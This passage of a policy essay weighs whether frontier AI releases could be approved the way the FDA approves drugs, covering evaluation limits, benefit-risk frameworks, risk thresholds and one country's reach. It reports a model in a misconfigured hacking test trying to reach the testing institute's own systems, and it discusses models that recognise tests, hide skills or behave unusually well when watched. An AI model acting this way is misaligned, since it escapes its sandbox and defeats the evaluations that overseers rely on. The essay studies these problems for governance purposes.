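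Drug dosing is partly comparable, since a trial at too low a dose can miss a side effect. But a drug's label recommends doses that the sponsor tested, although doctors may legally prescribe others. After an AI model is released, users keep finding better ways to use it for months, and other companies build tools that make it more capable.

### Dangers without probabilities

A pivotal trial can also catch harms that nobody was looking for. Trial staff record every serious illness among the participants, whether or not anyone suspects the drug caused it, then compare the treated and control groups. Most AI evaluations record only what their designers chose to score.

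Evaluators who review everything a model did during a test sometimes learn something important that the test wasn't designed to measure. In one hacking test, which AISI had misconfigured so that it was impossible to solve, a model tried to reach the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about such dangers. The first, which the economist Frank Knight wrote about in 1921, concerns events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to. A model helping to cause a war might be an example, since there is no record from which to calculate how often that happens. The second concerns events that nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

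Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' stress tests included bad scenarios, but none with a severe enough fall in American house prices. Red-teaming has the same weakness, because testers mostly look for failures they can already imagine.

This kind of ignorance prevents the usual comparison of risks and benefits. A regulator can multiply a 0.1% chance of liver failure by the number of patients and compare the result with the number of lives a drug would save. If nobody can quantify a danger, the regulator has to judge how much to fear it. Carpenter and Ezell add that worst-case scenarios should include how people would respond, since society may have time to act against a disaster that seems unstoppable in theory.

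### Results that nobody publishes

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with those in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials to be positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, companies and researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made them look positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to favour the drugs, but only 51% of all the trials did. Turner's team could find the difference only because the FDA had required companies to submit all their trials.

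Nobody can yet make the same comparison for AI. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 review of developers' reports on their chemical and biological evaluations, in which no developer's report met all the criteria for transparent reporting. When details are missing, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is hiding bad results. A developer can also shape a result without suppressing anything, for example by choosing which version of the model to test or how many attempts to allow. A regulator would need to see every test and how the developer ran it.

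Leaked questions also distort results. If test questions end up in the training data, a model may score well because it has already seen the answers. A test of dangerous knowledge would then overstate the model's capability, and a test of good behaviour would overstate its safety.

### How the evidence could improve

Supporters of approval can reply that drug trials were also poor when regulation began, and that AI evaluators don't have to rely on a model's behaviour in tests. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report that in some cases researchers have recovered reasoning about graders that a model never wrote down. If such methods became reliable, an evaluator could check whether a model had recognized a test before trusting its good behaviour. They can't yet replace a trial, because they may find some hidden reasoning but can't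 show that they have found all of it.

A staged release would help much more with rare failures. If monitors catch a share d of all failures and raise no alarm in N uses, the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(N × d). Suppose a developer releases a model to a limited group, who use it ten million times. Even if the monitors catch only one failure in ten, a record with no alarms puts the failure rate below about three in a million. A test of 3,000 runs with no failures puts it only below about one in a thousand, a limit more than 300 times as high.

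This calculation depends on knowing d, and AISI's findings suggest that d may be falling as models become harder to monitor. The first users may also be more careful or better behaved than the public. The method requires failures that developers can survive and correct, so it can't be used for the worst harms.

Incident reports could add to the evidence after a full release. Like reports of drug side effects, they would be hard to interpret unless developers also disclosed how many people had used the model and for what.

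Independent testers could deal with selective reporting if the law gave them access to the model and to the developer's own results. They would also need to be independent of the government's decision-makers. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards for identifying covered models and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. These outside experts could catch mistakes, but they would have to rely on the same uncertain measurements as everyone else.

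### Why danger is easier to show than safety

For now, a regulator could justify refusing a model much more easily than it could certify one as safe. A few careful demonstrations of a model breaking into realistic networks are enough to prove that it can. Failing to get a model to break in proves less, because the testers may have used poor tools or given up too soon. A model that recognizes a test can also hide a skill or behave unusually well, but it can't fake a working attack when the testers check the result.

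A regulator should still be careful when a test suggests that a model is dangerous. The written biology tests of 2025 suggested a larger threat than the laboratory trial could detect, so a regulator that refused models on written scores alone would probably have blocked some that added little risk. The regulator should also ask for evidence that the tested ability would help someone do harm, preferably from a trial with a control group.

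The evidence can support some limited findings of safety too. A regulator might conclude that a hosted model with particular safeguards at most doubles novices' success at a particular task, and let that finding expire after six months. It couldn't responsibly extend that finding to trained scientists, to the same model with published weights, or to untested dangers. If the law let a regulator refuse a model only for a demonstrated danger, developers would therefore release some models whose dangers the tests had missed. Requiring developers to prove their models safe against every serious danger would, with today's tests, keep almost every frontier model off the market.

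## Whether benefits can be weighed against risks for a general-purpose model

Drug agencies approve drugs with serious known side effects if the benefits to patients are large enough. If a regulator could do the same for AI, it wouldn't have to choose between refusing only models with demonstrated dangers and refusing nearly all of them. But to weigh benefits against risks, the FDA has to know what a drug is for and who will take it.

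### How the FDA weighs a drug

A 2012 law requires the FDA to use a structured framework to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the framework as a table. In each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons.

- **Analysis of condition:** what the drug is meant to treat, who has the disease, and how it affects their health and daily lives.
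- **Current treatment options:** how well existing treatments work, what harm they do, and which patients they fail.
- **Benefit:** how large the effect was in trials, how long it lasts, and whether the trials measured something that matters to patients.
- **Risk and risk management:** how severe, frequent and reversible the side effects are, whether doctors can predict or monitor them, and how well the proposed precautions would work.
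- **Conclusions:** whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the other four rows.

The framework has no formula or score. The first two rows largely determine how much risk reviewers will tolerate. They accept more danger and more uncertainty for a serious disease that has no treatment, and less for a preventive medicine that healthy people will take. If a drug isn't worth its risks for everyone with the disease, the FDA may approve it for a narrower group, such as patients who haven't been helped by other treatments. It may also refuse a drug that some patients would be willing to take despite the risks, because it judges the effect on the whole intended population.

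### A tolerance for error that depends on the disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. They started by measuring how bad each disease is for the people who have it:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

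Each year lived with a disability is weighted from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (as bad as death). Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, compared with 0.05 for prostate cancer, which many men live with for years. The same formula gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment in general.

In their model, approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, and rejecting a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease. If p is the probability that the drug works, approval does less harm on average when p × severity is greater than (1 − p) × 0.07, or

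p > 0.07 / (0.07 + severity).

Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs entering these trials work. They also count harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug and others wait for a good one. They then find the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total harm.

| Disease | Severity | Probability of working needed for approval | Best chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
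| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 21% | 8.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

The usual threshold is 2.5% for every disease. In the journal version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) report slightly different ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

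In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok concluded from the earlier version that the FDA is far too conservative. He added that strict standards do more harm than the model estimates, because expensive trials also discourage companies from developing drugs. But for five of the 25 diseases, including diabetes and breast cancer, the best threshold is stricter than the usual one.

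The 27.9% figure also depends on generous assumptions. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would cure everyone. A drug that removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer would need about a 50% chance of working, not 9%. And if only one in ten candidate drugs worked, the best false-pass rate for a trial of the same size would fall to about 9%. The general result, that a regulator should tolerate more wrong approvals when patients have more to lose by waiting, is more reliable than the exact numbers.

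### What is missing for a general-purpose model

A reviewer who tried to fill in the FDA's table for a frontier model would have trouble with the first row, because people use the same model to plan lessons, look for new antibiotics and find flaws in software. Looking for antibiotics might justify considerable risk and planning lessons very little, but a decision to release the model covers all these uses.

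The benefits are also hard to add up. A drug trial measures one or two main outcomes, while a model may save millions of people a few minutes each on different tasks and occasionally help with a major discovery. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how shipping regulators have used company revenue to estimate an industry's benefits, but point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science. Revenue can also overstate what a new model adds, because customers may have switched from a rival that was nearly as good.

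The people who bear the risk may never have used the model. The case for leniency with pancreatic cancer drugs depends on the same patients facing both the disease and the side effects. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may have gained nothing from the model.

Drug regulators have some experience with harm to people other than the patient. When the FDA reviews opioid painkillers, it counts misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed them. For vaccines and other drugs against infectious diseases, it considers the risk of transmission. Carpenter and Ezell add that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs to look for in biological products. Harm to outsiders therefore doesn't rule out weighing benefits against risks, but the FDA can draw on records of overdoses and infections, while no comparable records exist for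 AI catastrophes.

### How one unknown number reverses the decision

In a hypothetical case, a regulator is deciding whether to allow a one-year hosted release of a new model. The model would bring $5 billion more in benefits than the models already available. It might also help someone cause a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion.

If the release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of that catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 billion. The release is worth $4 billion on balance, so the regulator approves it. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the regulator refuses. The decision changes at 1 in 2,000.

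A tenfold error could also reverse a decision about a drug, but a larger trial or follow-up study can often correct it. No current evaluation can correct such an error for an unprecedented catastrophe, so the regulator could be basing its decision on a guess even if it published a detailed calculation.

A tenfold error in the estimated benefit matters just as much. At the higher probability, a benefit of $50 billion would justify the release. A developer seeking approval could therefore argue for a larger benefit instead of a smaller risk, and the regulator would find either claim hard to check.

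### Limits that leave out benefit

One alternative is to compare each model with a maximum acceptable risk set in advance. Koessler and colleagues call this maximum a risk threshold and give examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they were worth.

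The regulator doesn't consider benefits when applying such limits, but according to Koessler and colleagues, whoever sets the limits should always take benefits into account, and may allow more risk for a more valuable activity. Because benefits aren't considered again for each model, a developer can't argue for an exception whenever it has an exciting new one.

A regulator that sets a limit on risk still has to estimate the risk. With a maximum of 1 in 5,000, the regulator in the example would approve the model at the lower probability and refuse it at the higher one, just as it did when it weighed the benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Experts would work out how a model could contribute to a disaster and estimate what level of capability would push the risk over the limit. The regulator or developer would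 test each model for that capability, which is easier to measure than the risk. The uncertain risk estimate would help set the capability threshold but wouldn't decide each release by itself.

Copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle how strict a limit for AI should be, because existing limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report accepted probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. Some regulators also set disproportionately strict limits for large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with ten deaths and one in ten million for an accident with 100, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. A regulator that compared only average losses would require the larger accident to be ten times less likely.

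A limit for each model also lets the total risk grow with the number of models. Twenty releases a year, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, would add up to an annual risk of about 1 in 500. Regulators would need a limit for the whole industry as well, or a stricter limit for each model as releases became more frequent.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, uses a similar approach. Developers that sign it define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and add a safety margin. They may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The rules for judging acceptability don't mention benefits, though they don't stop a developer from considering them when choosing its tiers. Benefits appear more clearly in the Code's guidance on safeguards,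 which encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medicine.

### Comparison with models already available

Marginal risk is the risk that one more release adds. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, that risk is small, and refusing to approve a new model protects few people. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but warn that a percentage increase can mislead. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

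As in an uplift trial, the estimate of a model's added risk depends on the baseline, which could even include models that other developers are expected to release soon. The regulator should use the same baseline for benefits. If a model adds almost no risk because rival models can do the same things, it probably adds little benefit either.

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' releases into account. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists five companies' safety frameworks as they stood in November 2025. OpenAI's version, from April 2025, let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but only after OpenAI had confirmed that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment. Under its May 2025 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards in a similar situation, because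 its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. Meta's framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could bring Meta's model below the threshold.

Each developer may use the others as an excuse. Five developers might each have a model that would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it were the first of its kind, but only 1 in 20,000 if a rival had already released one. If the limit for each model is 1 in 10,000 and each developer assumes that a rival will go first, all five models pass. Together they add a risk of about 12 in 10,000, or 12 times the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn about this kind of reasoning, in which every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

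Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a developer often can't stop its rivals, and if they release anyway, withholding its own model gives up that model's benefits and hardly reduces the danger. That is a reasonable argument for one company, but a regulator with a veto over all five doesn't have to accept their predictions about each other. It can measure each model's added risk against only the models already available, in which case the first applicant fails and so do the other four. It can also measure the total increase in risk since a fixed date, so that many small increases don't erode the standard.

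The EU Code limits comparisons in a similar way. Its rules on safer models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, let a developer reduce some of its obligations by showing that its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works, which usually rules out a competitor's closed model. A developer can't use these rules to justify a dangerous model by comparing it with a more dangerous one, though the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability.

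The Code makes one direct allowance for what others have released, by exempting a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. A regulator deciding on a release could reason the same way, as long as it kept track of the total risk.

### Approval for some uses or some users

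A regulator could also weigh benefits against risks for one use at a time. For a tool that only reads X-rays, reviewers can fill in every row of the FDA's table, from the disease to the existing alternatives. But approving individual uses doesn't control how people use a general assistant, because anyone with access can ask it for almost anything.

Limiting who can use a model is easier to enforce while the developer hosts it. The regulator might first allow access to security firms, hospitals and research laboratories that have a good reason to use a powerful model and something to lose by misusing it. Suppose that in the earlier example these users would receive 40% of the benefit but account for 5% of the risk. The table shows the expected net value of each choice if a full release would add the stated chance of catastrophe.

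| Decision | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +$4 billion | −$5 billion |
| Vetted users only | +$1.95 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Limited access is worthwhile at both probabilities, so the regulator doesn't need to know which is right. Limited access would do more harm than good only if a full release carried a risk above 1 in 250.

This result depends on vetting customers removing most of the risk. That is plausible for criminal misuse, but much less so for the risk that the model escapes its developer's control or that a foreign government steals the weights, since either could happen even if every customer were trustworthy. Vetting also excludes people who would use the model well, such as students or small foreign companies without the right credentials.

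Staged access, which the European Commission lists as an example of a safety measure, is a plan to give more people access to a model as monitoring provides more evidence. This makes the first approval decision matter less and gives the developer a reason to keep monitoring after release, provided the regulator can actually refuse the next stage.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

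Any release involves accepting some risk, even if nobody states how much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not make clear what that means in practice. The Code sets out much of the process but lets developers define acceptable risk themselves, as long as they explain and justify their criteria. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

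Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on the public. Each side also knows things the other doesn't. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about criminals, hostile states and weak points in national infrastructure.

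FEE's article suggests letting individuals decide instead. Tabarrok argues that the FDA could provide information, as *Consumer Reports* does, and leave patients and doctors to judge which drugs are worth the risk. The argument is strongest for a dying patient who would bear the consequences. It could also apply to an AI writing tool if the worst likely result is a bad essay. But if a model could help cause a pandemic, a customer can't accept that risk on behalf of everyone else.

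Public preferences are also harder to infer for AI than for ordinary dangers. Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept when driving, but drivers choose to travel and benefit from the trip. Others have held public consultations, as American nuclear regulators did when setting safety limits.

Drug law divides the work between politicians and experts. Congress sets the general standard, and in 2018 it recognized that the FDA may consider the misuse of controlled drugs in its decisions. The FDA then judges each product, using evidence from patients about which benefits matter to them and which risks they would accept. For AI, engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help cause a disaster, but they have no special expertise in how much of that risk other people should have to accept. Congress could decide that, along with which benefits count, and leave a regulator to judge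 whether a model stays within the limit.

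## How far one country's veto reaches

Congress could limit how much risk an AI model may pose to the United States, but it couldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing one. A national regulator has the most power over developers that want to sell in its country. It has much less over models that anyone can download, and very little over what people in other countries do with models that are legal there.

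### Leverage over a firm that wants to sell

A developer gains by applying for approval in a country when

chance of approval × profit from that market after the wait > cost of the tests.

Suppose a model would earn $2 billion in profit worldwide in the year before a better model replaces it. Suppose also that one country's tests cost $20 million, its review takes three months, and the developer has an 80% chance of passing. The wait uses up a quarter of the model's year, so the developer can expect 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of what it would have earned in that country without a review.

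| | Profit there without a review | Expected profit with one | Left after paying for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with 40% of the world market | $800 million | $480 million | +$460 million |
| Country with 1% of the world market | $20 million | $12 million | −$8 million |
| Large country, but the developer gives its weights away and sells little there | $10 million | $6 million | −$14 million |

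Suppose a large country and a small one both require approval before a model is released. If a developer applies only in the large country, residents of the small one go without the model, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. If another developer gives its weights away without applying in either country, people in the large country can download the model anyway.

Publishing a model's weights can make commercial sense. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own machines, so the model can spread much further than Moonshot's servers would allow. Such a developer loses little if one foreign country refuses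 to approve its model. Amazon also publishes the weights of its Ergo model, but it has a vast American business, so the US government has far more leverage over Amazon than Ergo's revenue alone would give it.

A strict country's rules can also affect what people get elsewhere. A company will sell the strict version everywhere if keeping two versions would cost more than the sales it would lose by dropping the lenient one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the strict rules come from the EU. Safety tests should spread this way more easily than restrictions on use, because a developer that has tested a model for one government already has the results for the others, whereas it can switch off a feature in one country and leave it on in another.

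### Why European drug rules became stricter

In medicine, European rules moved towards the FDA's stricter ones. Carpenter and Ezell write that European regulators had previously accepted cheaper experiments that measured fewer benefits and risks, let companies summarize their data instead of reporting it in full, and set an easier standard for approval.

Market size probably explains much of the change. Americans account for nearly half of the world's spending on medicines, so a large drug company can hardly afford to skip the FDA. It designs its main trials to satisfy the FDA, which gives it most of the data that a stricter European regulator would want. Raising the European standard therefore cost companies less than if they had sold only in Europe.

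The FDA's reputation also gave other governments good reason to copy it. Around 1960, companies sold thalidomide in West Germany, Britain and dozens of other countries, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug, and *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected American births at 17.

Thalidomide also shows how well a national veto works against a harmful drug. The victims were the children of women who took it, so keeping it out of American pharmacies prevented nearly all the harm it would have done to Americans. A veto could keep an AI model off the American market, but hackers abroad could still use it to attack American hospitals.

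### What AI companies have done about local rules

No large market has yet run a full approval system for frontier models, so the closest evidence comes from privacy law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. In the same week, it gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The Italian order probably contributed to that change, though other governments were asking similar questions.

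Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and released it a month later. In June 2024, Meta said it couldn't yet bring upgrades of its Llama-based assistant to Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that Meta blamed compliance with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

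The reason for a delay isn't always clear. When a new ChatGPT voice feature was delayed in the EU in 2024, the press pointed to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. But that ban covers only workplaces and schools, as Taylor Wessing notes, and OpenAI released the feature across the EU that October. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspected American companies of delaying products to make a political point. The companies said they were being careful.

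The best count so far comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, the researchers attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. This split is tentative because they judged causes from public sources, often the companies' own explanations.

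Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for products that handle images, sound or video. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period covered by the data. The EU and the UK have broadly similar privacy laws, so the higher European figure probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI.

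Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the study. That fits the inequality, because Meta gave most of its models away and earned little from them directly. But Meta was also arguing with European regulators over training on its users' posts, which could explain the figure just as well.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best models for long. The longest wait for the top-ranked model was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software companies could use the model through the API from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access, because American export controls led Anthropic to pull two models.

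So most large developers accept a big market's rules, at least when compliance takes them weeks or months. A veto with expensive tests and a real chance of refusal would be harder for them to accept. It would also depend on the regulator's access to models. A regulator can order a test of a model on sale in its country, but it can only request access to one that isn't. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May 2026, while EU officials were unsure whether they would get to examine the newest American models, OpenAI wrote to the European Commission to offer access to a model that can find and exploit security flaws.

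### Downloads, copies and attacks from abroad

In January 2025, Italy's privacy authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights. In September 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image models had excluded people and companies based in the EU. The licence deterred law-abiding companies, but it also couldn't stop copies of the models from entering the EU.

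Safeguards don't reliably carry over to the copies. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. People who run a model on their own machines can also get around whatever safeguards it has.

A regulator could still order local cloud companies, app stores and employers not to use an unapproved model. That would greatly reduce ordinary use, and with it the harm to ordinary users. But criminals would ignore the order, and it wouldn't apply to those in other countries.

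A model released in one country can already be used to attack people in another, including one that refused to approve it. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the fix reaches users. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack people who hadn't received the update. It produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim, who could be in any country.

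People can also reach hosted models from countries where they are blocked. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of using resellers and proxy services to get around regional blocks and collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models. The companies allegedly did this for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American developers' terms restrict its use for building competing models. If the companies could get around the blocks on that scale, a person in a country with a veto could surely reach an unapproved model hosted abroad.

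*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which also found Chinese organizations training models on the output of American ones. The agencies go further, calling distillation the core of the six companies' development, but their advisory contains a dating error. It says DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 by the middle of 2025, although GPT-5 did not come out until that August. The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is much stronger than the evidence about how much they depend on doing so.

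Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, makes the usual distinction between hosted and open-weight releases matter less for a veto. Even after a developer withdraws a hosted model, a competitor's model already trained on its outputs keeps what it learned.

### How far behind the open models are

A veto on a closed model can keep its abilities from spreading only until an open-weight model matches them. Most recent estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models fall between three and seven months.

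Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

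| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of several | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of several | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
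| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 |

It is hard to tell whether open models are catching up. AISI's own figures show the gap in hacking narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the high end of that range. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap grew each day that no better open model appeared. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

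All these figures compare public releases. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lead is longer. AISI also warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

A gap of six months would still be useful. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January that is very good at finding security flaws, and a foreign open-weight model catches up in July. If the regulator allows only vetted security teams to use the first model, they get six months to repair software before attackers have anything comparable. AISI also describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. After July, criminals can get the same ability from the open-weight model, while the restriction still prevents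 honest customers from using the American one. A regulator would therefore have to follow foreign open-weight releases closely and reconsider its refusals when those models catch up.

### Whether a veto would help China

Opponents of a veto worry that American companies would wait for permission while Chinese ones released what they liked. Customers might then move to models that no American official had examined. When Moonshot unveiled K3, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Advocates of approval also take the concern seriously, and *Certified Safe* lists the burden on American innovation among the main challenges for its plan.

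If American companies have a four-month lead, a three-month review could leave them only one month ahead on the public market. That assumes Chinese developers would progress just as fast without access to the American model. If they rely heavily on distillation, they can't start copying a model until they can query it, so delaying its release would delay them too. A veto is therefore less likely to let China catch up if the US agencies' account of distillation is right. The opponents' argument is much stronger if Chinese developers mostly make their own progress.

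Companies also compete on how many customers they can serve, not only on who releases first. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers because it lacked computing power, while American companies with more computing power can serve more customers even if they release a little later. The American military and vetted companies could also be allowed to use a model during its review. But a company that loses three months of sales on every model has less money to build the next one, and this loss grows with each release.

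The opponents' case is strongest against a veto that covers only American or only closed models. The current voluntary US review examines certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Because open-weight releases can't be reversed, this gap leaves no chance to correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

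### Controlling chips and cloud computing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control much of the supply. Export controls can therefore slow foreign developers that would never apply to an American regulator for approval. A law could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power for a large training run. But Carpenter and Ezell note that countries with rules that cost less to comply with might attract laboratories and data centres.

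Distillation weakens chip controls, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. The controls also do little once someone has published a model's weights. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. At these prices, few criminals would need to rent enough machines to attract a cloud company's attention.

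American developers can make distillation harder by looking for suspicious accounts and sharing what they find. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The altered answers could hurt a legitimate customer wrongly flagged as a copier, and they would complicate testing if the developer flagged an outside evaluator.

### Sharing tests and minimum standards

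Small countries could gain leverage by acting together. In the earlier example, no developer would pay $20 million for tests to enter a country with 1% of the market. If 20 such countries accepted the same tests and the same decision, the developer could expect $240 million and would apply. The EU does this for many medicines: one application to the European Medicines Agency covers every member country.

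Full mutual recognition between large powers is harder. Even after decades of cooperation, the EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of most drug factories, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. AI regulators would start with less agreement on how to measure risk. They might also refuse to share the details of a test that shows how a model helps make a weapon. If one regulator wrongly approved a model, every country that relied on its decision would repeat the mistake.

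Agreement on minimum standards would leave each country free to require more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state laws and foreign laws already share many elements, including published safety frameworks, risk assessments and measures to prevent catastrophic harm, and calls this an emerging global baseline. But the baseline mostly governs how developers manage and disclose risk, so two countries could both meet it and still disagree about whether to allow a particular model.

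CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a possible future in which developers of open-weight models adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputations and their access to the European market. That is plausible for a company like Amazon, or for a Chinese developer that wants European business customers, but less likely for a developer that earns almost nothing in Europe.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that common rules matter far more for AI than for medicine, because harm from a model can spread so widely. They also see a drawback in making rules too uniform, since countries that all do the same thing can't learn from each other's experiments. Countries could keep some of that learning by agreeing on minimum rules for the most dangerous abilities and setting their own rules above that minimum. To limit open-weight releases, the agreement would have to include China, whose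 companies publish the most capable open-weight models, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

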